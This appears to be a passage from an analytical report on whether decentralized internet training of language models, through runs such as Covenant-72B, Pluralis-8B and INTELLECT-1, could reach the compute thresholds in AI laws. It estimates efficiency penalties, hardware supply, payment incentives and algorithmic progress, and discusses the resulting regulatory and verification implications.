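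Two findings make training over slow connections more practical. The SWARM method, published in 2023, uses a "square-cube law". Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data sent between machines but quadruples the arithmetic each machine does, so communication takes a smaller share of the time as models grow. Pluralis's Protocol Models compress the activations sent between machines into far fewer numbers, which cuts the traffic up to 100-fold. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), a related paper, suggests that decentralized training "may be more advanced than many researchers are aware", and cites a public run of this kind that trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

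In the best demonstration, described by Avraham and colleagues, 330 contributor nodes trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days. The nodes were mostly consumer graphics cards on internet connections. The system split the model into seven stages, with several machines working on each. Lightweight programs sent every batch through the fastest available machine at each stage and skipped any that had failed. From time to time, machines holding the same stage averaged a small fraction of their parameters in the background. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the model's error stayed close to that of a comparison run in a data center.

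In smaller tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training still worked when some machines were ten times faster than others. Quality fell only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging. So Pluralis has met several of the requirements Long listed in 2024, though at less than a tenth of the 100 billion parameters he had in mind.

### What the savings cost

Spreading out a training run makes it less efficient in two ways. Chips may sit idle or do extra work to cope with slow connections, so the same training takes more hardware. Each operation may also improve the model less, so reaching the same quality takes more operations.

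The amount of extra hardware needed varies a lot between systems. Pluralis-8B processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster would have, so it needed about 1.6 times the hardware. INTELLECT-1's machines spent about 82 percent of their time computing and Covenant-72B's about 94 percent, but these figures account only for time lost to communication.

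The loss in effectiveness matters more for very large networks, and researchers know less about it. Charles and colleagues trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with DiLoCo, using one, two, four and eight replicas. With eight, the final error was 3.9 percent higher than under data parallelism for the smallest model and 1.1 percent higher for the largest. Even small differences matter because error falls very slowly as developers add compute. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted, error is proportional to *N*^−0.095, where *N* is the number of parameters, and compute grows with *N*² because bigger models also get more data. Making up for the 1.1 percent therefore takes about 12 percent more parameters and 25 percent more compute. By the same calculation, making up for the smallest model's 3.9 percent takes more than double the compute.

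Epoch AI summarizes these results by saying that going from one node to eight is like losing a factor of 1.5 in compute. If every eightfold increase in nodes has the same effect, it extrapolates, a 10,000-node network would need about six times the compute of a centralized run for the same performance (10,000 is about 8^4.4, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6). Epoch AI calls this estimate naive, and it could be too high or too low.

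It may be too pessimistic, because the penalty shrinks as models grow. At 10 billion parameters, a run with four replicas was 0.29 percent worse than ordinary training, and one with two replicas was slightly better. Newer methods may help too. *SPICE* (2026) has each machine send fewer numbers to more of its peers, which limits the loss of quality as the number of replicas rises.

But eight replicas are far from 10,000, and Charles and colleagues did not go beyond four for their two biggest models. Training with many more may also work less well. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found that the changes from different learners point in almost unrelated directions, so they largely cancel out when averaged. The average of *M* changes is only about 1/√*M* as long as each one, which is a quarter as long with 16 learners and would be a hundredth with 10,000. Averaging the lengths and directions separately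 recovered much of the loss in a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 learners, raising its score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. The same model scored 37.6 with eight learners. The team expects larger models and more data to narrow the gap.

The penalty also depends on what counts as a node. If the 29,000 H100s that would reach 10^26 operations in 100 days were split into 3,600 servers with eight chips each, Epoch AI's rule would give a penalty of about 5. Grouping them into 30 small data centers with about 1,000 chips each would lower the penalty to just under 2, and that estimate requires much less extrapolation. Splitting each replica across many machines, as Pluralis does, would also keep the number of replicas down. Wasted operations still count toward a compute threshold, so an inefficient run would reach the threshold with a weaker model than an efficient one.

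### The runs so far

Developers have now completed several substantial pretraining runs over the internet. Reinforcement-learning runs such as INTELLECT-2 are easier to spread out, but they start from an already trained model. The table compares the internet pretraining runs with three models trained in ordinary data centers. Compute is estimated with the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The scores come from tests that Lidin and colleagues ran on all the models except Pluralis-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Guessing would score about 25 on either.

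| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved contributors | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet, approved contributors | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
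| Pluralis-8B | Internet, open to anyone | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-7B (Meta) | Data center | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 |
| K2 (LLM360) | Data center | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta) | Data center | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

INTELLECT-1 used only two of the basic tricks, 8-bit numbers and DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges. At its peak, its scattered hardware consisted of 14 nodes with eight H100s each, or 112 data-center chips. The resulting model was mediocre, but not extremely so for its compute. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute.

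Consilience, which Nous Research trained with DeMo, did poorly on these tests. Its training used more than three times the compute of LLaMA-2-7B, but it did no better than guessing on MMLU. Decentralized training may not be the cause, since Nous used a different mix of data, including a large amount of code. Still, completing a training run doesn't guarantee a good model, which people who cite only the number of parameters tend to overlook.

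Covenant-72B is much stronger evidence. It roughly matches K2, which was trained with slightly more compute, and it beats LLaMA-2-70B on MMLU but loses to it on HellaSwag. After further training for conversation, it scored 63.9 on a set of school mathematics problems, well behind K2's 79.0, but did better than K2 on harder competition problems. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled. LLaMA 2 dates from 2023, and Covenant-72B was trained on newer, better-filtered data. That advantage could hide some loss from the training method, but the results suggest the loss was not crippling.

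Anyone could join the Covenant run without approval, but in practice contributors needed access to very expensive servers. Each contributor held a complete copy of the model, which required at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips more powerful than the H100. Software scored each contribution by checking whether it improved the model, and contributors earned rewards through a blockchain. About 17 contributors took part in a typical round, with a limit of 20, and at least 70 took part at some point during the run.

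The contributors' internet connections were also probably better than the report suggests. It describes nodes limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, which exchanged updates in 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing. But even after 146-fold compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at the stated speed. The figures make sense if the limit applied to each of the eight chips in a server, in which case a contributor could download at up to 4 gigabits per second. Contributors also had to download one another's updates, which came to about 40 gigabytes per round with 20 contributors. With 10,000, it would be 20 terabytes unless the network combined the updates along the way.

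### How far this is from the thresholds

Covenant-72B was the largest pretraining run of its kind when it appeared in March 2026, and nobody seems to have published a larger one as of early December. It used 4.8 × 10^23 operations. A run would need about 20 times as many to reach the EU's threshold and about 200 times as many to reach 10^26.

Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth will not prevent frontier-scale training over the internet, which it calls "likely feasible". Its estimate starts from INTELLECT-1. Using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Developers normally increase the data in proportion to the model, so training it would take 64 times the compute. Synchronizing in the background would allow the model to double in size again, which would multiply the compute by another four. The total would be about 1.5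 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below 10^26. SparseLoCo already compresses much more than Epoch AI assumed. However, Epoch AI warns that developers have not tested many of the methods at scale or in combination.

Combining Covenant's scale with Pluralis's method of splitting a model among contributors could be the hard part, and no published run has done it. Under the rule that Charles and colleagues use, 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations would suit a model with about 900 billion parameters. Training a conventional model of that size would take about 14 terabytes of memory, roughly ten times what each server in the Covenant run has. Contributors would need much larger installations or would have to split each copy of the model among themselves, as Pluralis did with a model about a hundredth of the size.

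The strength of the evidence for step 1 therefore depends on who owns the hardware. Step 1 is already true for a single company with several sites, since OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 that way. Google's experiments suggest that such a company could manage with much slower connections than it would probably choose to buy. The evidence goes up to about 5 × 10^23 operations for separate contributors with data-center servers, and about 3 × 10^22 for people with consumer graphics cards. Anything larger is extrapolation, though it is reasonable because nobody has identified a technical barrier between these runs and 10^26 operations.

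The Covenant run also suggests that bandwidth may not be the most important limit. Its model was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 but trained on hardly any more text, so it took only eight times the compute. Increasing the text in proportion to the model's size would have taken about 50 times the compute. Partway through, Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule because there were too few contributors to process the planned amount of text in time.

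## How much computing power open networks can gather

Step 2 of the futility argument is that developers outside the regulated companies can gather enough hardware for a large run. People who reject the argument on grounds of scale mostly dispute this step. They accept that the training methods work but say open networks have far too few chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need, and that the biggest companies can adopt any improvement that suits them. Epoch AI made the fullest calculation, in its December 2025 essay on internet training.

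### The gap in compute and speed

The largest decentralized pretraining runs that Epoch AI counted had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4, whose training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, is the largest Epoch AI knows of. Contributors finished Covenant-72B after Epoch AI's essay appeared, and its training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, still about 1,000 times fewer than Grok 4's. Clark wrote that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

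Epoch AI also compared speeds. It estimated that Templar, the largest active network, was performing 9 × 10^17 operations per second while training Covenant-72B. Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could perform about 3 × 10^20, roughly 300 times as many.

That estimate seems too generous to the network. According to Lidin and colleagues, each contributor processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, a round took 1,270 seconds, and an average of 16.9 contributors took part. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that gives

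16.9 × 11.8 million × 6 × 72 billion ÷ 1,270 ≈ 7 × 10^16 operations per second.

The dates of the run suggest an even lower average. It began on 12 September 2025, according to Templar Research, and TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* reported in early February that it had finished. Over those five months, the total computation averages about 4 × 10^16 operations per second. Epoch AI may have used the chips' rated speed, which training never reaches. If 7 × 10^16 is right, the Atlanta site was more than 4,000 times faster than the network.

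Data centers have also grown since then. In late November 2026, the largest site that Epoch AI tracked was Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data center in Memphis, with computing power equal to that of 1.475 million H100s. If training uses 30 percent of the chips' rated 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI assumed for Atlanta, Colossus 2 can perform about 9 × 10^20 operations per second, or 13,000 times as many as the Covenant network.

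### When the networks would catch up

Although the networks are far behind, Epoch AI found that they had been growing much faster. The largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 every year, and

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(network growth ÷ frontier growth) = log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5.

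Epoch AI estimates that the networks would need five and a half years to catch up. If the gap shrinks fourfold a year, that implies a current gap of about 2,000 times (4^5.5 = 2,048), so the figure of 1,000 is probably rounded. Consilience 40B, for example, used about 1,700 times less compute than Grok 4, a gap that would take 5.4 years to close. Either way, the networks would catch up around 2031, and Epoch AI concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

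The result depends heavily on the growth rate. If the networks grew 10-fold a year, the gap would halve each year and take ten years to close, and if they grew 5-fold, it would never close. The 20-fold average also includes years when the runs were tiny and easy to outdo. One early volunteer project that Long describes trained a model with 72.5 million parameters.

Growth has been much slower recently. INTELLECT-1 used 6 × 10^22 operations in late 2024, and Covenant-72B, apparently still the largest run by compute, used eight times as many. Over two years, that is growth of about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure for frontier runs is higher, and so is the growth rate of the largest single data center, whose capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024 (about 3.3-fold a year), according to Epoch AI. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one well-funded project could change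 it. Companies also rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders don't know exactly how far ahead they are. But there is no sign that the networks have been catching up over these two years.

However, a network can cross a compute threshold without reaching the frontier, which keeps moving while the threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it. The table shows how long the largest open run would take to reach each, starting from Covenant-72B's total in December 2026.

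| Growth of the largest open run | To the EU's 10^25 | To 10^26 | To a frontier growing 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold a year | 1 year | 1.8 years | 5 years |
| 10-fold a year | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 10 years |
| 5-fold a year | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | Never |
| 2.8-fold a year | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | Never |

Even at the slowest rate, an open network would cross the EU's threshold before 2030 and the American one in early 2032. Epoch AI's forecast is therefore a good reason to doubt that open networks will overtake the big companies, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will exceed the thresholds in today's laws. How much crossing those thresholds would matter depends partly on what a model trained with that much compute can do by then, since developers keep needing less compute to reach the same ability.

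The networks could also run out of hardware to recruit. Epoch AI thinks they have room to train models with 50 to 5,000 times more compute, and that their current growth could last three to six years. These estimates don't fit together very well. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, the networks would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8. Three to six years would be about right for growth of 4-fold a year, which is the rate at which the gap with the frontier is closing, so Epoch AI may have confused the two rates. If growth stopped after 2.8 years, frontier training compute would have grown almost 100-fold by then, and the networks would still be about 20 times behind.

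### What volunteers could supply

The lower end of Epoch AI's range is based on Folding@home, a protein-simulation project and the largest volunteer computing effort so far. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second early in the COVID pandemic. At that rate, it would have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of 10^26.

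The estimate is optimistic in some ways. Folding@home's peak was temporary, and Long puts it at only 1.2 × 10^18 operations per second. Epoch AI also counted every operation the volunteers' machines could perform, whereas for data centers it assumed that training uses 30 percent of the rated speed. The same assumption would lower the Folding@home total to about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold. Folding@home's work was also far easier to distribute than training, because each volunteer could run a simulation without constantly exchanging results with the others.

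On the other hand, home computers have improved a lot since 2020. Folding@home had about 2 million devices, of which 1.4 million were ordinary processors, so perhaps 600,000 were graphics cards. If 600,000 people now each offered a gaming card that did a tenth of an H100's useful work, the cards would together perform 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Even after some loss of efficiency, such a run could cross the American threshold. It would need about 1,800 times as many machines as the 330 that trained Pluralis-8B, all connected for more than three months. That many suitable cards probably exist, but their owners would need a reason to keep them running, since each would use about as much electricity as a small heater.

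### What payment could attract

Long pointed out in 2024 that Folding@home peaked at about a hundredth of the capacity that Meta planned to buy in a single year. He therefore wants to pay contributors, and he cites Bitcoin as evidence that payment would attract "orders of magnitude" more hardware than any central cluster has.

Bitcoin pays people to run machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles, which keeps the currency's records secure. Long cites an estimate that these miners used 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, an average of about 17 gigawatts. That is about 71 times the 0.24 gigawatts that Meta's planned 350,000 H100s would draw at full power. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, another startup building a training network, makes much the same comparison but concedes that "not all compute is fungible".

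Long compared electricity use because Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point arithmetic, but for the same reason the comparison is weak evidence about training. Mining machines contain chips designed for a single calculation, and nobody could train a model on them. Bitcoin is better evidence that a network with no central owner can get strangers to spend a lot of money on equipment, so the amount they spent is a more useful measure than the electricity they used.

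Epoch AI estimated the cost of building the Bitcoin network from one mining company's figures. The company said that each exahash per second of capacity (a billion billion guesses per second at Bitcoin's mining puzzle) cost $30 million to build. Bitcoin's capacity was about 943 exahashes per second, so the whole network would cost about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. It calculated that the same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations.

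More recent prices support this. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion in August 2026, when it had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. At that price, $30 billion would buy about 0.8 gigawatts, or 930,000 H100-equivalents. A paid network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin could therefore easily pass 10^26 operations, even if it wasted most of its computing power.

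But it would not be orders of magnitude larger than a central cluster. The answer changes completely with the choice of measure and benchmark:

| Measure | Bitcoin | Central benchmark | Bitcoin's size relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, as Long compared it | 17 GW | Meta's 350,000 H100s: 0.24 GW | 71 times |
| Power, against one company's fleet | 17 GW | OpenAI at the end of 2025: 1.9 GW | 9 times |
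| Power, against one site | 17 GW | Colossus 2 in November 2026: 1.25 GW | 14 times |
| Cost of equipment | $30 billion | Colossus 2 in August 2026: $35.8 billion | 0.8 times |

The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Long's original benchmark of 0.24 gigawatts was also too low, because it covers only the chips. Epoch AI says a whole data center typically draws about twice as much.

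The power and cost comparisons differ so much because AI hardware costs much more per watt than Bitcoin's equipment. At Colossus 2's price, 17 gigawatts of AI data centers would cost about $650 billion, more than 20 times what Bitcoin's equipment cost. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 10 gigawatts of AI chips could perform 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, so 17 gigawatts could perform about 170 times the total used to train Grok 4. But Bitcoin's history gives no reason to think that a paid network could raise $650 billion.

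Ethereum is a better precedent for Long's argument. Until 2022 it also paid miners, and many of them used graphics cards, which can train models. Gensyn says that at its peak the network used about 70 terawatt-hours a year across several million cards. So payment has already brought together a lot of roughly suitable hardware, though much of it would have too little memory for a large model unless contributors split the model between them.

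However, paying for training is harder than paying for mining, because it takes work to check that a contributor has really trained on the assigned data. Anyone can check a solved Bitcoin puzzle almost instantly. The Covenant run had an average of 24.4 active contributors, of whom the scoring software selected an average of 16.9 per round. The organizers kept some in reserve to replace anyone who dropped out, so almost a third of the machines on offer were not contributing at any one time.

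The network also has to raise the money. The part-ownership that Long proposes would lose its value if anyone could copy the model out of the network, because a company could then run the copy more cheaply in a data center. Covenant-72B did not solve this problem, because its organizers released the model for anyone to download and rewarded contributors through the blockchain instead. A large network could perhaps fund itself for a while from investors who hope for later profits, as many cryptocurrency projects have, but $30 billion is a lot to raise for a model that earns nothing until it is good enough to compete.

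### The hardware that already exists

A network could also recruit AI chips that somebody has already bought. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that the world's working stock was 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. The 29,000 H100s that could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days are about 0.14 percent of that stock. Even if a very large network needed six times as much compute to train an equally good model, as Epoch AI's rough extrapolation suggests, it would need less than 1 percent of the stock.

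The supply of AI chips is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI thinks a significant share of the stock may sit idle for long periods, but doubts that a network could obtain more than a fraction. By its count, five companies own 71 percent of the stock, and they have little reason to lend it to a competitor.

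For everyone else, cost is the main obstacle. Each Covenant contributor needed eight B200s, which together cost about $50 an hour according to *Orion-100B*, a report by Macrocosmos, a startup with a rival system. At the Covenant run's speed per contributor, reaching 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 2,900 such contributors instead of Covenant's 17. They would spend about $350 million in total, compared with $140 million in the earlier example of rented H100s. Plenty of companies could afford that, but a network has to persuade thousands of people to each pay a share.

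Macrocosmos tried to make joining cheaper by splitting the model between contributors. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that the startup trained a model with 100 billion parameters on 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centers. Each chip cost only $1.25 an hour. The article calls this the largest decentralized run announced, which is true by number of parameters but almost certainly not by compute, since 48 A100s would take about a year to match Covenant-72B's total even at their full rated speed. Macrocosmos has shown that a contributor can join with one fairly cheap chip, but it has not yet attracted thousands of contributors.

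The Covenant run and Orion-100B used different parts of the same blockchain network, Bittensor. The part behind the Covenant run has not produced a larger model since. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) reported that Covenant AI, the company that organized the run, had left, and that the network now planned a model with a trillion parameters. Training a conventional model of that size on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would cross the American threshold. At the speed of the Covenant run, that training would take 56 years.

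In August the same part of the network produced a much smaller model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition in which contributors trained separately instead of pooling their hardware. Each started from the best model so far, tried to improve it by any method they liked, and submitted the result. A measurably better submission became the new starting point, which happened 203 times. The winning model has about an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B, but scored 75.3 on MMLU compared with Covenant-72B's 67.1. Contributors chose their own hardware and training time, and Dendrite Holdings gives no figure for their total compute.

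## Whether capable models need less compute each year

Step 2 depends on both how much hardware open networks can gather and how much they need. Training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations each year because developers keep finding better methods. Even a network that never grew could therefore produce a worrying model eventually.

Better chips and better algorithms both make training cheaper, but only better algorithms can bring a model below a legal compute threshold. Chip improvements let each dollar buy about 1.3 times as many operations each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), but they don't change the number of operations a model needs. Better *algorithmic efficiency* reduces that number, because a model can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

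The compute needed to match a given model's performance has been falling for a long time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, a halving every 16 months.

### How fast the requirement falls

For modern language models, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They first combined 1,324 test results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

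capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Models in the same family share their methods, so comparing the small ones with the large ones gives *k*. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same capability a year later could therefore cut compute by a factor of

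e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of *k*. The LLaMA 2 family alone implies a fourfold fall each year and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold fall, and the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists some lower estimates: about threefold a year from Gundlach and colleagues, a guess of fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an Epoch AI figure equivalent to slightly under threefold.

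Suppose that a capability costs 10^26 operations today. At sixfold a year, it will cost the 4.8 × 10^23 that Covenant-72B used after

log(10^26 ÷ 4.8 × 10^23) ÷ log 6 = log 208 ÷ log 6 ≈ 3 years.

The last column of the table allows the networks to grow as well, at the slow rate of the past two years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Years until Covenant-72B's compute is enough | Years if the largest open run also grows 2.8-fold a year |
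|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 4-fold | Amodei's guess | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 20-fold | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 1.8 | 1.3 |

In the last column, the network's run would take between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations. The resulting model would match one that exceeds the American threshold today, but the run would stay under even the European threshold. This is a much stronger argument for step 2 than the growth of the networks alone.

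The compute that open networks need for a given capability will fall sixfold a year only if they benefit fully from every improvement, and so far they have not. Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released roughly two years before the Covenant run began. At that rate, Covenant's contributors should have needed less than 3 percent of Meta's compute, but they used 57 percent. One pair of models can't establish the general rate, and the Covenant team was mainly testing a training method. But the sixfold figure describes frontier developers, who have private data and unpublished techniques.

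Some improvements may also help large runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* raises this possibility for the methods that have most improved language models. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test it and assumed the rate of improvement is the same at every scale. If the gains are larger at 10^25 operations than at 10^23, open networks will reach a given capability later than the table suggests.

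### What a threshold of 10^26 now misses

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high.

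The total includes reinforcement learning, according to a Twitter clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. California's SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so most of the year's Claude models seem to fall below its threshold. Anthropic did not need decentralized training for this, because its models took less compute than lawmakers expected.

The threshold may still catch Anthropic's largest models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training compute on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that, given Kaplan's wording, these models could have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guessed about 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0, and also guessed that methods discovered since then have cut the requirement about threefold, so matching that model would still take 10^26. Even outsiders who follow the subject closely have to guess. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 for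 an earlier group of Claude models, and halved the estimate of the hardware behind them after reading the disclosure.

Kaplan's figures also imply a smaller gap between companies and open networks. Covenant-72B used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4 but at most about 200 times less than most of the 2026 Claude models. But a network capable of 10^26 operations could not necessarily build one of those models, because the count for a single model leaves out the experiments its developer ran to learn how to train it. The count may also leave out the training of a larger model whose outputs were used to train the smaller one, a technique called distillation, which Nesov suspects Anthropic used for one of the models. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

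On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish new training methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous models need smaller clusters than the planners assumed, inspectors won't be watching some of those clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had already concluded in 2025 that the amount of monitored compute has to grow over time or be large from the start.

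Dean Ball's 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional described the same difficulty for domestic law. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies, so lawmakers have to raise it to spare the small ones. But a higher threshold misses more of the capable models, because developers are learning to build them with less compute. Ball's example was GPT-4, which he described as having 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important benchmarks. Comparing parameter counts is weak evidence of compute savings, though, because a small model trained on a huge amount of text can still take a lot of compute.

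The final version of SB 1047 shows how a legal threshold can move in the wrong direction. To be covered, a model had to cost more than $100 million to train and use more than 10^26 operations. Once $100 million buys more than 10^26 operations, each fall in chip prices raises the effective compute threshold. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year and algorithms become six times as efficient, the compute needed for a model of fixed ability would shrink relative to that threshold by a factor of almost eight every year.

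Ball also pointed to OpenAI's o1 models, which gave better answers when they had more time to reason. Some of their ability comes from compute used after training, when they answer questions, and a training threshold does not count it. He thought neither o1-preview nor o1-mini would have met SB 1047's definition of a covered model, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of frontier models.

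The obvious response is to lower the threshold. A draft bill in Congress would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says Anthropic wrote the bill and warns that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

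Kaplan's disclosure four days after those remarks makes 10^25 look more reasonable, because it is at most about ten times below what most of the 2026 Claude models used. But Sacks has a point about startups, since 10^25 operations cost about $14 million at two dollars per chip-hour, which many startups could afford.

Another option is to measure something other than compute. Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss improves when methods improve, even if compute stays the same, so such a limit would not go out of date the way 10^26 has. But pretraining loss doesn't measure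 what a model later learns from reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve scientific problems.

### Why better methods also help the leaders

Needing less compute each year does not necessarily bring a decentralized network closer to the big companies. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues argued in a 2024 analysis that better methods let more developers reach an existing capability, but also let each developer get more from the compute it already has. The developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first.

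Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* graphs capability against compute. A better method shifts the whole curve, so a developer can reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. In the formula that Ho and colleagues use, everyone with access to the new method gets the same increase in *b*, which cancels out when two developers are compared. A company with 1,000 times more compute than a network therefore stays ahead by 0.168 × ln 1,000 ≈ 1.16 points, however good the methods become. That is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Frontier models have improved by about 0.55 points a year, so the network would stay about two years behind.

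A lasting lead delays the spread of particular dangerous abilities but doesn't prevent it. A model good enough to help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. The lead reduces that danger only to the extent that governments and companies have used the intervening two years to prepare. Rules for the largest developers would still apply to the first models with a new ability, when regulators know least about it.

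### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, may also be easier to do on open networks. A model attempts many problems, a program grades the answers, and a trainer adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely. Most of the compute goes into the attempts, called rollouts, which machines can generate without exchanging anything with each other.

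Prime Intellect used this property in 2025 for INTELLECT-2. As Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe it, one round went as follows:

1. A trusted central cluster sent the latest version of the model to relay servers, and contributors' machines downloaded it from there.
2. Each machine attempted mathematics and programming problems. The software assigned the problems, so that contributors could not pick easy ones.
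3. The machines returned their attempts, with compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Validators used the fingerprints to check that contributors had run the right model, up to 100 times faster than generating the attempts again.
4. The central cluster updated the model using 4,096 approved attempts.

The machines receive far more data than they send back. The model was 62 gigabytes and took 14 minutes to reach all of them, while 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to less than 200 megabytes of text. In pretraining, every contributor would have to send back an update about as large as the model, unless the network compressed it.

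Contributors could also keep working while they waited for a new version of the model, because the main run used attempts from a version at least two steps old. In a smaller test, training worked as well with a delay of four steps as with none. Generating attempts takes less memory than training, but a 62-gigabyte model is still too big for a single gaming card. The scattered machines did more than 80 percent of the computing, about 4.5 times as much as the central cluster.

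The resulting model was hardly better than the one Prime Intellect started with, QwQ-32B from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
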